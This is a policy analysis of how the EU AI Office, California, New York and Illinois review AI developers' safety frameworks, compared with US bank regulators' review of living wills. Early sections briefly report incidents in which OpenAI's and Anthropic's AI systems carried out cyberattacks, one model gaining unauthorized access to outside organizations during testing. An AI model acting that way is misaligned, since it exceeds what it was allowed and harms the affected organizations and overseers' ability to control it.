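The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes that each was titled "Simple request for information", and that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the safety questions had gone to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Others did not get the questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with those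 developers. She did not name any company, so outsiders cannot tell whether Meta received the questions.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the questions covered three subjects:

- how companies protect models from theft by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of a model after release

OpenAI's public framework is vague about the attackers its security should stop and about its use of outside experts. If OpenAI received one of the requests in August, its reply should have supplied some of the missing detail. But Virkkunen described the requests as concerning what companies do, and did not mention any question about how well they had written it down.

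dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on October 9 that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI systems carried out several cyberattacks. Anthropic's model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient. This is the closest to a public finding of inadequacy so far, but it concerned the companies' accounts of the incidents and not, as far as anyone has reported, their frameworks.

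The Commission has also taken a sharper tone. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

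There has been enforcement activity, but none of it has publicly concerned the wording of a framework. The Commission does not appear to have opened formal proceedings, fined a model provider under the Act, published feedback on a framework, or issued guidance on how much detail one needs. An official might have sent every signatory detailed criticism in private, which the public record would not show.

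The incidents have also exposed a legal dispute that affects frameworks. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers told journalists in October that this exemption leaves the Commission without authority over the two companies' tests. Stanciuc reports the opposing view that the breaches could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

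If the lawyers are right, part of every European framework has a weak legal basis, because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach. Until a model went on sale, the Commission might be unable to fine a company for skipping tests it had promised to run during development. California's list expressly covers a company's use of its own models, so it does not have this gap. There may also be an argument over timing, because the duties in Article 55 already applied when OpenAI disclosed its breach in July, but the Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun and the promise of leniency had not expired.

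### The scientific panel

The AI Office can get help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a formal alert. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert needs a simple majority and allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and request measures. If 20 members, a third of the panel, agree, the panel can also seek information from a company through the Commission.

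Many of these experts test models for a living or study how to do it, so they are well placed to say whether a tier is measurable. But the panel could not send an alert merely because a framework was badly written, since the grounds for an alert concern dangerous models. It could still advise the AI Office informally on what a good tier looks like.

The scientific panel has so far concentrated on the incidents. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, it held a special meeting on October 9 about losses of control over models, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI. It met again on November 23.

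### The Signatory Taskforce

The AI Office also chairs the Signatory Taskforce, where it meets the signatories as a group. In March 2026 the Taskforce discussed two of the Code's vaguest items, aggregate forecasts and harmful manipulation.

The Code lets a signatory base its forecast of the next risk tier on estimates it has produced with other companies, but does not explain how competitors should produce these estimates. The companies have to keep their release plans from each other, both for commercial reasons and because competition law restricts sharing them. A neutral body could solve this by collecting the forecasts and returning only the median.

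A harder problem is that each company writes its own tiers. Suppose one company defines its second cyber tier by attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" and another defines it by tasks that take an expert eight hours. If the first expects to reach its tier in March and the second in September, the median date isn't meaningful because the two forecasts are about different capabilities. A useful joint forecast needs a shared definition of the tier that is precise enough for both companies to tell when they have reached it. Working on joint forecasts could therefore push signatories toward the measurable tiers that the Code requires and that most of them have not published.

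The Code requires risk tiers for manipulation, which companies barely know how to test. Here too it makes sense for companies to work together. Several could pay for one large experiment measuring how far conversations with their models shift people's opinions, compared with messages by professional campaigners. They could then set a tier at the point where a model shifts opinions as much as the campaigners do. With a shared method, no company would have to invent its own and then see rivals choose an easier one.

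The March meeting did not settle the matter quickly, at least in public. Anthropic's manipulation tiers from that month were only exploratory, and OpenAI's public framework from late May had no manipulation tiers.

The Taskforce raises an obvious concern because it lets companies help decide how much they must write. Every member will have to meet the standard the group agrees on, so each has a reason to prefer one it can easily meet. A joint standard could also weaken the Code's "state-of-the-art" requirement. That requirement becomes more demanding when one company moves ahead of the others, and none will if they first agree on a modest template. A signatory accused of vagueness could also defend itself by pointing out that its wording had been discussed in a meeting the AI Office chaired.

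This worry is stronger for some questions than for others. Companies know more than officials about how to measure persuasion, so a test the AI Office designed without them would probably be a bad one. But the AI Office should decide alone how much of the result a company must put in its framework, because that decision requires no secret data and the companies have an obvious interest in it. Similarly, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the AI Office keep issuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes, and that it review the chapter regularly, such as every two years.

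### Staff and secrecy

A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The drafting chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit alone. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

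The AI Office probably has enough staff to read frameworks, but too few for some of its other work. The chairs assumed that the safety chapter would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, which would give the AI Office roughly three to eight safety specialists per company. A competent official could read a 20-page framework in a day and list every tier that lacks a measurable condition. Checking whether the company's tests support its claims takes far longer, especially when it releases a new model every few months. The AI Office's staff also have to enforce the Act's transparency rules and prohibitions for many AI systems. A staff shortage would therefore be a good explanation for missing false claims but a poor one for accepting empty sections.

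Political caution may matter more. Soares reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law. Most companies with frameworks are American, so a fine is much more likely to start a trade dispute than a quiet request to improve a section. This gives officials another reason to prefer private dialogue. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organize a letter urging the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the first three to six months, four of which have passed, would probably "set the tone for years".

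Employees could help officials find gaps between a framework and what a company does. People who work with AI providers can report possible violations through the AI Office's secure tool. But Soder and Prović note that the EU's directive on whistleblowers probably does not protect staff outside the EU, where most of the leading developers do their research. An employee in San Francisco who sent in the internal testing manual would probably have to rely on American law for protection.

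Companies will tell the AI Office more if they trust it to keep their secrets, and Article 78 of the Act requires it to do so. This confidentiality makes it reasonable to demand an unredacted framework, but it also prevents anyone else from learning what the AI Office considers specific enough. CSET criticized the Code for expecting companies to publish so little, and the public also sees little of the regulator's response. If officials persuaded one signatory to replace "enhanced measures" with a list of safeguards, the company could leave its public summary unchanged, and a rival with an equally vague framework might never hear about it. US bank regulators, by contrast, publish the letters telling banks what is wrong with their plans.

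## How US bank regulators rejected inadequate resolution plans

Those letters concern resolution plans, also called living wills, in which a large bank explains how it could go bankrupt without needing a bailout or bringing down other firms. Like an AI safety framework, a resolution plan is a company's own account of how it would handle a disaster it might cause, and the law lists what the plan must cover. The largest banks filed their first plans in July 2012. In 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks and limited the growth of one, Wells Fargo, until it wrote a better plan.

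Before the 2008 financial crisis, Lehman Brothers and its rivals had not prepared for bankruptcy, because no law required it and they saw no need, according to the Federal Reserve and Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC)'s *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)*. The government could therefore either let an unprepared firm collapse or rescue it. In response, Section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets to plan for their own "rapid and orderly resolution". The Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, review the plans.

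### The content list and the legal test

The agencies' 2011 rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014) has a much longer and more exact list of required contents than any of the AI laws. A bank must name the senior manager responsible for the plan. It must list its important subsidiaries, with the percentage of each that its parent owns, and estimate how long each major step of the bankruptcy would take. It must give "detailed descriptions" of its assumptions and of the "range of specific actions" it would take. It can't assume that a government will rescue it, and its board must approve the plan.

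Under the rule, the agencies have 60 days to check whether a plan is "informationally incomplete", and a bank that left something out normally gets 30 days to supply it. The agencies can also reject a complete plan if they jointly determine that it is "not credible or would not facilitate an orderly resolution" in bankruptcy.

A bank might plan to sell its trading business to a rival over one weekend and list every contract that would change hands. The agencies could reject even such a complete and detailed plan if no rival could afford the business. California's act has no such test of quality.

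The rule does not define "credible", which makes the test vaguer than most of the items on the list. But it does define the goal of an orderly resolution, which must be completed within a reasonable time and substantially reduce the risk that the bank's failure would seriously harm US financial stability. A reviewer can therefore ask of any passage whether the plan would still achieve that goal if the passage were wrong.

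If the agencies reject a plan, the consequences increase in steps:

1. The agencies send the bank a joint notice that identifies each deficiency.
2. The bank submits a revised plan within 90 days, unless the agencies set another deadline. It must explain in detail what it changed and why the plan is now credible.
3. If the revised plan is late or still inadequate, the agencies may impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or limit the bank's growth, activities or operations. These measures end when the bank fixes the deficiencies.
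4. If the bank has not fixed them within two years, the agencies may order it to sell assets or operations. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal financial regulators.

Both agencies must agree at every step. A deficiency is a weakness that both believe could undermine the plan's feasibility. A weakness that only raises questions about feasibility is a "shortcoming", which the bank must address in its next regular plan. If one agency finds a deficiency and the other finds only a shortcoming, the weakness counts as a shortcoming.

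### Nearly four years to the first rejection

The content list alone did not produce good plans. The agencies found significant gaps in the July 2012 plans. In April 2013, they issued guidance on five obstacles that every bank had to address, such as the risk that foreign regulators would not cooperate.

The banks filed again in October 2013. In August 2014 the agencies sent letters to eleven of them, including JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Credit Suisse and UBS. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies provide feedback on second round resolution plans of "First-Wave" filers* (2014) describes two common failings. The banks had made "unrealistic or inadequately supported" assumptions about how customers, investors, trading partners and regulators would behave. A bank might assume that its trading partners would keep dealing with its subsidiaries right after the parent company went bankrupt.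 The banks had also failed to make, or even identify, the changes to their structure that would make bankruptcy manageable.

The FDIC's board concluded that none of the eleven plans was credible. The Federal Reserve did not join that finding, so the agencies could not issue formal notices of deficiency. They warned that they expected to reject the next plans, due in July 2015, if the banks did not respond to the criticisms. American Banker reported that the French bank BNP Paribas and the British banks HSBC and RBS later received similar criticism of their 2014 plans.

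In *Wall Street’s Biggest Banks Purposefully Flunk ‘Living Will’ Test* (2014), the chief executive of the advocacy group Better Markets argued that workable bankruptcy plans were the last thing Wall Street wanted, because they would end the prospect of bailouts. This motive is plausible, since creditors lend more cheaply to a bank they expect the government to save. But the agencies had given the banks only one round of guidance by then, and banks that did not yet know how much detail would satisfy a regulator would also be likely to submit vague plans.

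In April 2016 the agencies jointly rejected plans from this group for the first time. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) names five banks, which had until October 1 to fix the deficiencies.

| Bank | Subjects of the joint deficiencies |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Liquidity, legal structure, derivatives, triggers for board action |
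| State Street | Shared services, legal structure, capital, liquidity |
| Wells Fargo | Errors in the plan, shared services and regional sales, legal structure |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Shared services, strategy for a temporary "bridge" bank, legal structure |
| Bank of America | Liquidity, triggers for board action |

The agencies disagreed about two other banks' plans, so those banks had only shortcomings to fix. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible. Citigroup was the only one of the eight banks whose plan neither agency rejected.

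### How the agencies told JPMorgan that its plan lacked detail

JPMorgan planned to put only its parent company into bankruptcy. Before filing, the parent would send money to its main subsidiaries so that they could keep operating or shrink in an orderly way. The plan works only if the parent files in time. For example, if the subsidiaries will need $50 billion, and the parent has $80 billion but is losing $10 billion a day, the board has three days to act before the parent has too little left to cover that need.

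JPMorgan had given its directors "playbooks" for this situation. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) wrote that the playbooks "lack detail regarding specific triggers", the procedures for informing the board, and the actions that would follow. The playbooks listed many actions, but "these actions are not linked to any specific trigger". The agencies required the bank to write "clearly identified triggers linked to specific actions". The triggers had to be based, at a minimum, on measures of the bank's capital, its liquidity and the markets.

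An adequate trigger might have read like this invented example: "When the parent's cash falls to 120 percent of what the subsidiaries would need, the treasurer tells the board within four hours, and the board meets that day to decide whether to send the subsidiaries the money." OpenAI's public framework has the same gap as JPMorgan's playbooks because it defines risk tiers without tying a specific safeguard to any of them.

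The agencies criticized several other kinds of vagueness that also appear in AI frameworks:

- JPMorgan's discussion of who might buy its businesses was "generic and could be applied to any business line". The agencies required an analysis of each business, with its likely buyers and the obstacles to a sale.
- The plan left some obstacles to be dealt with "at the time of the transaction". Google similarly leaves some safeguards to be chosen when a model reaches a threshold.
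- The bank's criteria for simplifying its legal structure gave it "a significant amount of discretion" to allow more complexity, whatever the effect on a future bankruptcy.
- The plan gave daily cash flows for only the first seven and last four days before the bankruptcy filing and the first three days after it. The agencies wanted forecasts for the whole period until the subsidiaries were stable.

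The agencies also rejected JPMorgan's assumption that it could move cash around the group as needed, a problem that more description would not have fixed. Suppose its London subsidiary had $5 billion more than it needed and its New York subsidiary $5 billion too little. Together they would seem to have enough, but British regulators might freeze the London cash to protect local customers. The agencies therefore told JPMorgan to measure each subsidiary separately and not to count one's surplus against another's deficit.

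The letter ended with blank tables for the bank to fill in. JPMorgan had to estimate, for each subsidiary, how its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) would shrink over 12 to 18 months and how much money it would lose. Because the tables required numbers, the bank couldn't respond with only a general commitment to orderly wind-down.

### Wells Fargo's failed revision

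Wells Fargo's plan contained errors serious enough that the bank had to resubmit its financial figures. The original projections showed the bank holding so much cash, and losing it so slowly, that they did not support the plan's premise that the bank had failed. The agencies could catch this because the plan included numbers. They treated the errors as a deficiency because the errors suggested that senior managers had not checked the plan.

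The other two deficiencies were mostly about missing detail. The Federal Reserve and FDIC (2016) wrote that some of the bank's criteria for organizing its subsidiaries "lack the specificity required for consistent implementation". The bank had also not identified all the services, such as shared computer systems, that its businesses would need to survive separately. The agencies added that merely stating that the banking subsidiaries provided these services "does not suffice".

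All five banks sent in revisions by the October deadline. In December 2016 the agencies found that four had fixed their deficiencies, but Wells Fargo had fixed only its deficiency on errors and oversight. According to American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted*, the agencies said much of the bank's approach to its legal structure was confined to a few sentences of aspirational guidance. They objected that the bank had not explained what would guide its evaluation of matters such as size and growth, or what actions would keep its structure in line with its bankruptcy strategy.

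The agencies barred Wells Fargo from setting up international banking entities and from acquiring any non-bank subsidiary. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016) also describes two further steps. If the bank's next revision, due March 31, 2017, was still inadequate, the agencies would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level. If it had not fixed the problems by December 2018, they could require it to sell businesses.

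These restrictions were a real burden for Wells Fargo, which had bought a commercial finance business in Australia and New Zealand that August and an investment manager in October. It submitted another plan in March. On April 24, 2017, the Federal Reserve and FDIC accepted the plan and lifted the restrictions after a little over four months (*Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies*, 2017). According to Wells Fargo (2017), they also found no deficiencies in the bank's next full plan.

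### Later rounds and the present retreat

The agencies replaced the rule in 2019 but kept the same legal test. The new version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Resolution Plans* (2023), distinguishes full, targeted and reduced plans, so a bank does not have to rewrite its whole plan each time.

In June 2024 the agencies found weaknesses in how four banks planned to wind down their derivatives. Bank of America's method would not work for some transactions, Goldman Sachs's did not fully capture the complexity of its portfolio, and JPMorgan's could not update some economic conditions, according to Bloomberg (2024). These objections to particular inputs in a calculation were much narrower than those of 2014, when the agencies objected to whole sets of assumptions.

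Citigroup was the fourth. The FDIC considered its plan not credible, but the Federal Reserve found only a shortcoming. Reuters (2024) reported that if both had found a deficiency, Citigroup would have had to submit an improved plan and might have faced restrictions. Instead it had until July 2025 to fix the problem in its next regular plan. The Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce results of resolution plan review* (2024) adds that Citigroup had still not resolved a data-quality shortcoming in its 2021 plan. The bank had therefore carried this weakness into its next plan without a formal sanction.

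In the most recent round, the agencies reviewed the July 2025 plans of the eight US banks and 56 foreign ones and identified no shortcomings or deficiencies, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). They also found that all four banks had fixed their derivatives problems.

This could mean that the plans are now good, that the regulators have become more lenient, or both. Some evidence suggests leniency. In January 2026, Jonathan Gould, who heads the agency that supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, questioned the value and legality of many of the requirements (JD Supra, *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*). He later abstained from the vote on releasing the 2026 letters because he saw problems with the process (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback*, 2026). In a statement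 on the letters, the FDIC said it expected to discuss with the Federal Reserve whether to change parts of the process.

The FDIC has already gone further with the separate plans it requires from insured banks under its own rule. In April 2025 it waived content that required "speculative analysis" or that it considered of low value, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026). In mid-2026 it proposed to stop judging whether these plans are credible. It would check only whether a plan complies with the requirements "in all material respects", and the number of banks covered would fall from 48 to 32 (KPMG, 2026). Banks would also no longer publish part of their plan, S&P Global reports. The proposal does not change the section 165(d) plans, according to the law firm Freshfields.

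The proposal would move these bank plans closer to California's approach to AI, but the FDIC's list would remain much more exact than California's. The new version would add items such as how long the bank's systems take to process deposits and loans. A compliance check can still catch missing detail if the list requires something as definite as a processing time.

### Why the plans became more specific

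The 2011 rule required detail, but JPMorgan's playbooks still lacked it in 2015, after three rounds of plans. This is a bad sign for New York, which relies on the words "in detail" to get more from AI developers than California does. In banking, those words led to specific plans only in combination with other factors.

The most important of these was the test of quality, because it gave the agencies a reason to ask for particular details. They could point out that without triggers the board might act too late and the subsidiaries might run out of money, instead of arguing about how long a "description" of a playbook had to be.

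The test would have been nearly useless without feedback, because "credible" gives a bank little idea of what to write. Even the two agencies, reading the same plans with full access to the banks, disagreed about Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and later Citigroup. The banks learned what the word required from guidance in 2013, individual letters in 2014, further instructions in February 2015 and meetings with staff. The agencies listed this history in their letter to JPMorgan, which made it hard for the bank to claim it had no warning. If California sued an AI developer over a vague framework today, the developer could make that claim much more easily.

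Repeated filing also helped, because a bank that got a critical letter knew the same reviewers would check its next plan against that letter. The agencies counted a lack of "demonstrable progress" on a point they had raised in 2014 as a possible deficiency in itself. They also told Bank of New York Mellon to meet the deadlines in the project plan it had given them for simplifying its structure.

Graduated sanctions made it easier for the agencies to act. Ordering a large bank to sell a business is so drastic that regulators might never do it over a badly written plan. A ban of a few months on buying new subsidiaries is mild enough to be a believable threat, but still expensive for a bank that wants to grow. The agencies never had to use the later sanctions against Wells Fargo.

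Four banks fixed in less than six months what they had not fixed in the previous three years. By then they had formal notices that specified exactly what to write and faced sanctions if they didn't comply, and it is difficult to tell how much each contributed. The speed is consistent with Better Markets' suspicion, because the banks could evidently write better plans once they had to, but also with the more innocent explanation that they finally had clear instructions.

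Banks also had less reason than AI developers to avoid being precise. A resolution plan does not bind the bankruptcy court, and the rule does not require anyone to follow the plan if the bank fails. JPMorgan could therefore write a trigger of 120 percent without making a commitment that a prosecutor could enforce. Being precise still carried some risk for JPMorgan, as Wells Fargo's faulty figures show, but leaving the figures out was riskier. An AI developer in California faces more risk from being precise than from leaving figures out.

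### Doubts about the bank plans

The process was slow. Almost four years passed between the first plans and the first joint rejection. The agencies took nine months to answer the plans of July 2015, under six months for those of July 2017, and almost a year for those of July 2023. That pace may be tolerable for a bank whose structure changes gradually. But an AI company could release several new models in the same time, so a regulator might criticize a testing method that the company had already abandoned.

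The instructions may also have become too detailed. In 2016, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb called the combined demands "the most prescriptive and intrusive supervisory approach yet seen" and warned that pushing every bank toward one pattern could make them less able to cope with an unforeseen crisis. This is a serious objection, since the agencies themselves had said that the process was not "focused on a single solution for all firms". Once a regulator publishes a table, the easiest course for a bank is to fill it in, even if the table omits the bank's greatest weakness.

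The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the costs and benefits of resolution planning in April 2016. The companies with the largest non-bank businesses generally told GAO that planning had led to some operational improvements, while smaller ones said they had gained little. Both the companies and the regulators said the work had raised their costs. According to FindKnowDo's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Explain Recent Resolution Planning Determinations*, GAO also recommended a longer gap between filings to give regulators time to read each plan and banks time to respond. The largest banks' recent plans came two years apart, in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

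GAO also warned that too much secrecy could "undermine public and market confidence" in the plans. Each plan has a public section and a confidential one, and the agencies redact parts of their letters to banks. In the letter to Wells Fargo, they redacted the statement that they said lacked specificity. Other banks could learn from the published letter that the statement was too vague, but they could not read it. Even so, they learned far more about their regulators' expectations than signatories of the EU Code can learn from the AI Office.

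The biggest doubt is whether the plans would work. GAO called this uncertain, partly because none of the largest companies had used its plan to go through bankruptcy, and none of the eight US banks has done so since. Their plans are specific enough to check against each bank's facts, but nobody can know in advance how depositors, foreign officials and trading partners would behave in a panic.

Credit Suisse, one of the eleven banks that received letters in 2014, came closest to a real test of resolution planning when customers began withdrawing their money quickly in March 2023. It had spent more than a decade preparing for resolution in Switzerland and elsewhere, but the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it over a weekend instead of using the resolution plan. The central bank provided emergency loans, and the government guaranteed UBS against some of the losses.

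The case tested the American rule only indirectly, because the US plan covered only the bank's US business and the decision belonged to the Swiss. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, reviewed the case later that year and concluded that the resolution plan had given the authorities an alternative they could have carried out. But ministers still preferred something else when they had to decide within days. A company that has promised to hold back a dangerous model could be similarly tempted to break its promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

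### Bank plans and AI frameworks compared

The table sets the section 165(d) process beside three of the AI regimes.

| Feature | US bank plans | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the full text | Both agencies | No one automatically | No one automatically | The AI Office |
| Test of quality | Credible, and would allow an orderly bankruptcy | None | None | "State-of-the-art" |
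| Level of detail | "Detailed descriptions", refined by guidance | "Describes" | "Describes in detail" | From "high-level description" to "justification" |
| Official guidance on detail | Since 2013 | None | None yet, but an office can make rules | None yet |
| Feedback on each document | Public letters, partly redacted | None | None | Private, if any |
| How a regulator gets a rewrite | Joint notice and a deadline | Lawsuit | Lawsuit | Dialogue, with limited power to order one |
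| First sanction | Limits on the bank's business | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Fine for breaching the AI Act, up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| Duty to follow the document | No | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to it |

The EU comes closest to the bank model because the AI Office receives every signatory's framework and can hold it to a quality standard. But the EU has no step between a private conversation and a fine in which the regulator publicly identifies the inadequate passage and sets a deadline for fixing it.

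New York could supply the guidance that California lacks, and a rule defining "in detail" might help make AI frameworks more specific, as the blank tables did for bank plans. But New York's office has no power to reject a framework because the company's methods would not work. It could require a company to state what test result would make it delay a release, but the company could comply by naming a result that no model will ever reach.

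California is furthest from the bank model because it has no routine review that would catch a vague passage. The bank regulators had to review JPMorgan's plan, which is how they found that it lacked triggers.

The bank regulators also succeeded partly because both they and the banks could measure cash, and because supervisors had decades of experience and their own data on each bank. Regulators could tell JPMorgan to plan for at least 30 days of cash needs because everyone knew what a day's cash needs were. AI regulators would have to judge a biological threshold when the developer, its outside evaluators and METR's researchers may all be unsure how to measure it. Requiring a number is less useful when nobody knows which number indicates danger, but a regulator can still require the company to state what it measured, what result would make it act, and what it would then do.

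## Proposals to demand more than a description

A state that wants better frameworks can publish guidance on how much detail they need, require outside verification, or set safety standards itself so that less depends on what companies write. California moved toward verification and state standards in autumn 2026. But its new verification laws do not require any developer to have its framework checked, and its most demanding proposals are still recommendations.

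| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, on expert AI verifiers | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 | Nothing |
| California's AB 1405, on a registry of AI auditors | Law, with the registry due by January 1, 2029 | Use a registered auditor if it commissions certain audits |
| Illinois's audit duty | Law, from January 1, 2028 | Hire an independent auditor every year |
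| California's Executive Order N-9-26 | In force, but binds only state agencies | Nothing |
| California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations | Nothing, unless the legislature acts |

### Official guidance on detail

An agency could publish two versions of the same paragraph on cyber thresholds, one marked acceptable and the other too vague. Lawyers would copy the acceptable one, and the fair-notice defense would be much weaker. This would cost the state little. METR's example framework could serve as a first draft.

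Nonbinding guidance might have some legal effect in California. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, announced in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it would develop best practice with companies, which could later inform formal standards. It is "not seeking to mandate requirements", but the first subject on California's list is how a developer builds international standards and industry-consensus best practices into its framework. If the leading companies agreed that every threshold should specify a test, a developer that ignored the practice would find it hard to write that part of its framework.

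Companies could also use that heading to set their own standard. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027. They know the subject better than any state agency, but they would have to follow the body's standards, so they have a reason to make them easy to meet.

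The best objection to templates is that they go out of date while companies keep copying them. The AI Security Institute writes that AI progress has "outpaced several practices" for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A template from 2024 might have focused on testing finished models before release, and companies might still be using it.

An agency could avoid much of this by specifying only the form of a commitment. It could require companies to name a test, a result and the action that follows for each threshold, but let them choose all three. That rule would become outdated slowly and make frameworks checkable, though not necessarily strict.

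### Outside verification in California and Illinois

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law creates the status of "independent verification organization" for AI auditors that California's Government Operations Agency designates as expert in assessing AI risks. Applicants must disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. Verifiers may accept market-rate payment from the company they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending verifiers, and these must account for conflicts of interest, misrepresentations and cybersecurity lapses.

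The statute expressly does not require a developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A company's main legal incentive to get an audit is that a court may take it into account if someone sues the company over harm its AI caused, although the audit does not settle the case.

An earlier draft of the bill offered companies much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, though the plaintiff could have rebutted this. The presumption would probably have led more companies to seek verification, but a lenient certifier could also have helped a careless developer in court.

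Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires the state to open a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered people from conducting "covered" audits from that date. Covered audits assess the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, which would seem to include checking whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework. California will therefore control who may audit a framework, but it does not require anyone to have one audited.

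SB 53 originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opposition, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry.

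Illinois requires a yearly audit from 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's report must cover the company's internal controls, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. It also includes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

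### Whether an auditor can audit a vague framework

In Illinois, companies set much of the standard they are audited against, since the audits confirm compliance with companies' "own standards", as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights puts it.

Suppose a framework promises "safeguards appropriate to the risk", and the auditor finds that the company put a strong filter on one model and a weak one on another that was just as dangerous. If the company's internal manual required the strong filter for both models, the auditor could use the manual as the criterion and catch a failure that nobody could have proved from the public text. Without a useful manual, the auditor would have to decide what "appropriate" means, and the company could dispute the answer. The easiest course would be to confirm that a committee met, considered the risk and approved the weak filter, and then to conclude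 that the company had substantially complied.

American attestation standards, which cover accountants' reports on subjects other than financial statements, require criteria that are free from bias and allow reasonably consistent measurement. Two competent accountants could easily disagree about whether a company has "appropriate safeguards", so an accountant who applied this requirement strictly would refuse to give an opinion until the company supplied more precise criteria.

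Illinois may have adopted this rule implicitly. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the law as requiring audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". If auditors take that to include the rule on criteria, a developer with a vague framework could not get a clean report. The effect would resemble that of the specificity clause in California's vetoed SB 1047. But "generally accepted auditing standards" usually refers to audits of financial statements, and AI companies' auditors may not be accountants, so they could adopt a looser standard.

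The best objection to relying on auditors is that the developer chooses and pays them. A company that dislikes a strict auditor can hire a more accommodating one the next year. Illinois's ban on payment conditioned on results does not prevent this, because an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the reports helps a little. If one year's auditor recommended rewriting the section on thresholds and the company changed nothing, a lenient successor would have to overlook a published recommendation, and state lawyers might read both reports.

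### Standards set by the state

As public alarm grew over the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26 on September 18, 2026, nine days after signing the two audit bills. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* that some of the measures Newsom now wanted to explore had been part of SB 1047.

According to the text, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, the order speeds up both audit laws. The Government Operations Agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 1, 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813, and have its groundwork for the registry of auditors ready by December 1, 2027. Newsom also asked the agency for advice on four possible changes to state law:

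- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' offices
- having outsiders verify safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- making companies report more kinds of loss-of-control incidents

The order envisaged that frameworks would be verified under standards that an independent verification organization had found adequate. A private body would therefore have judged whether those standards were demanding enough.

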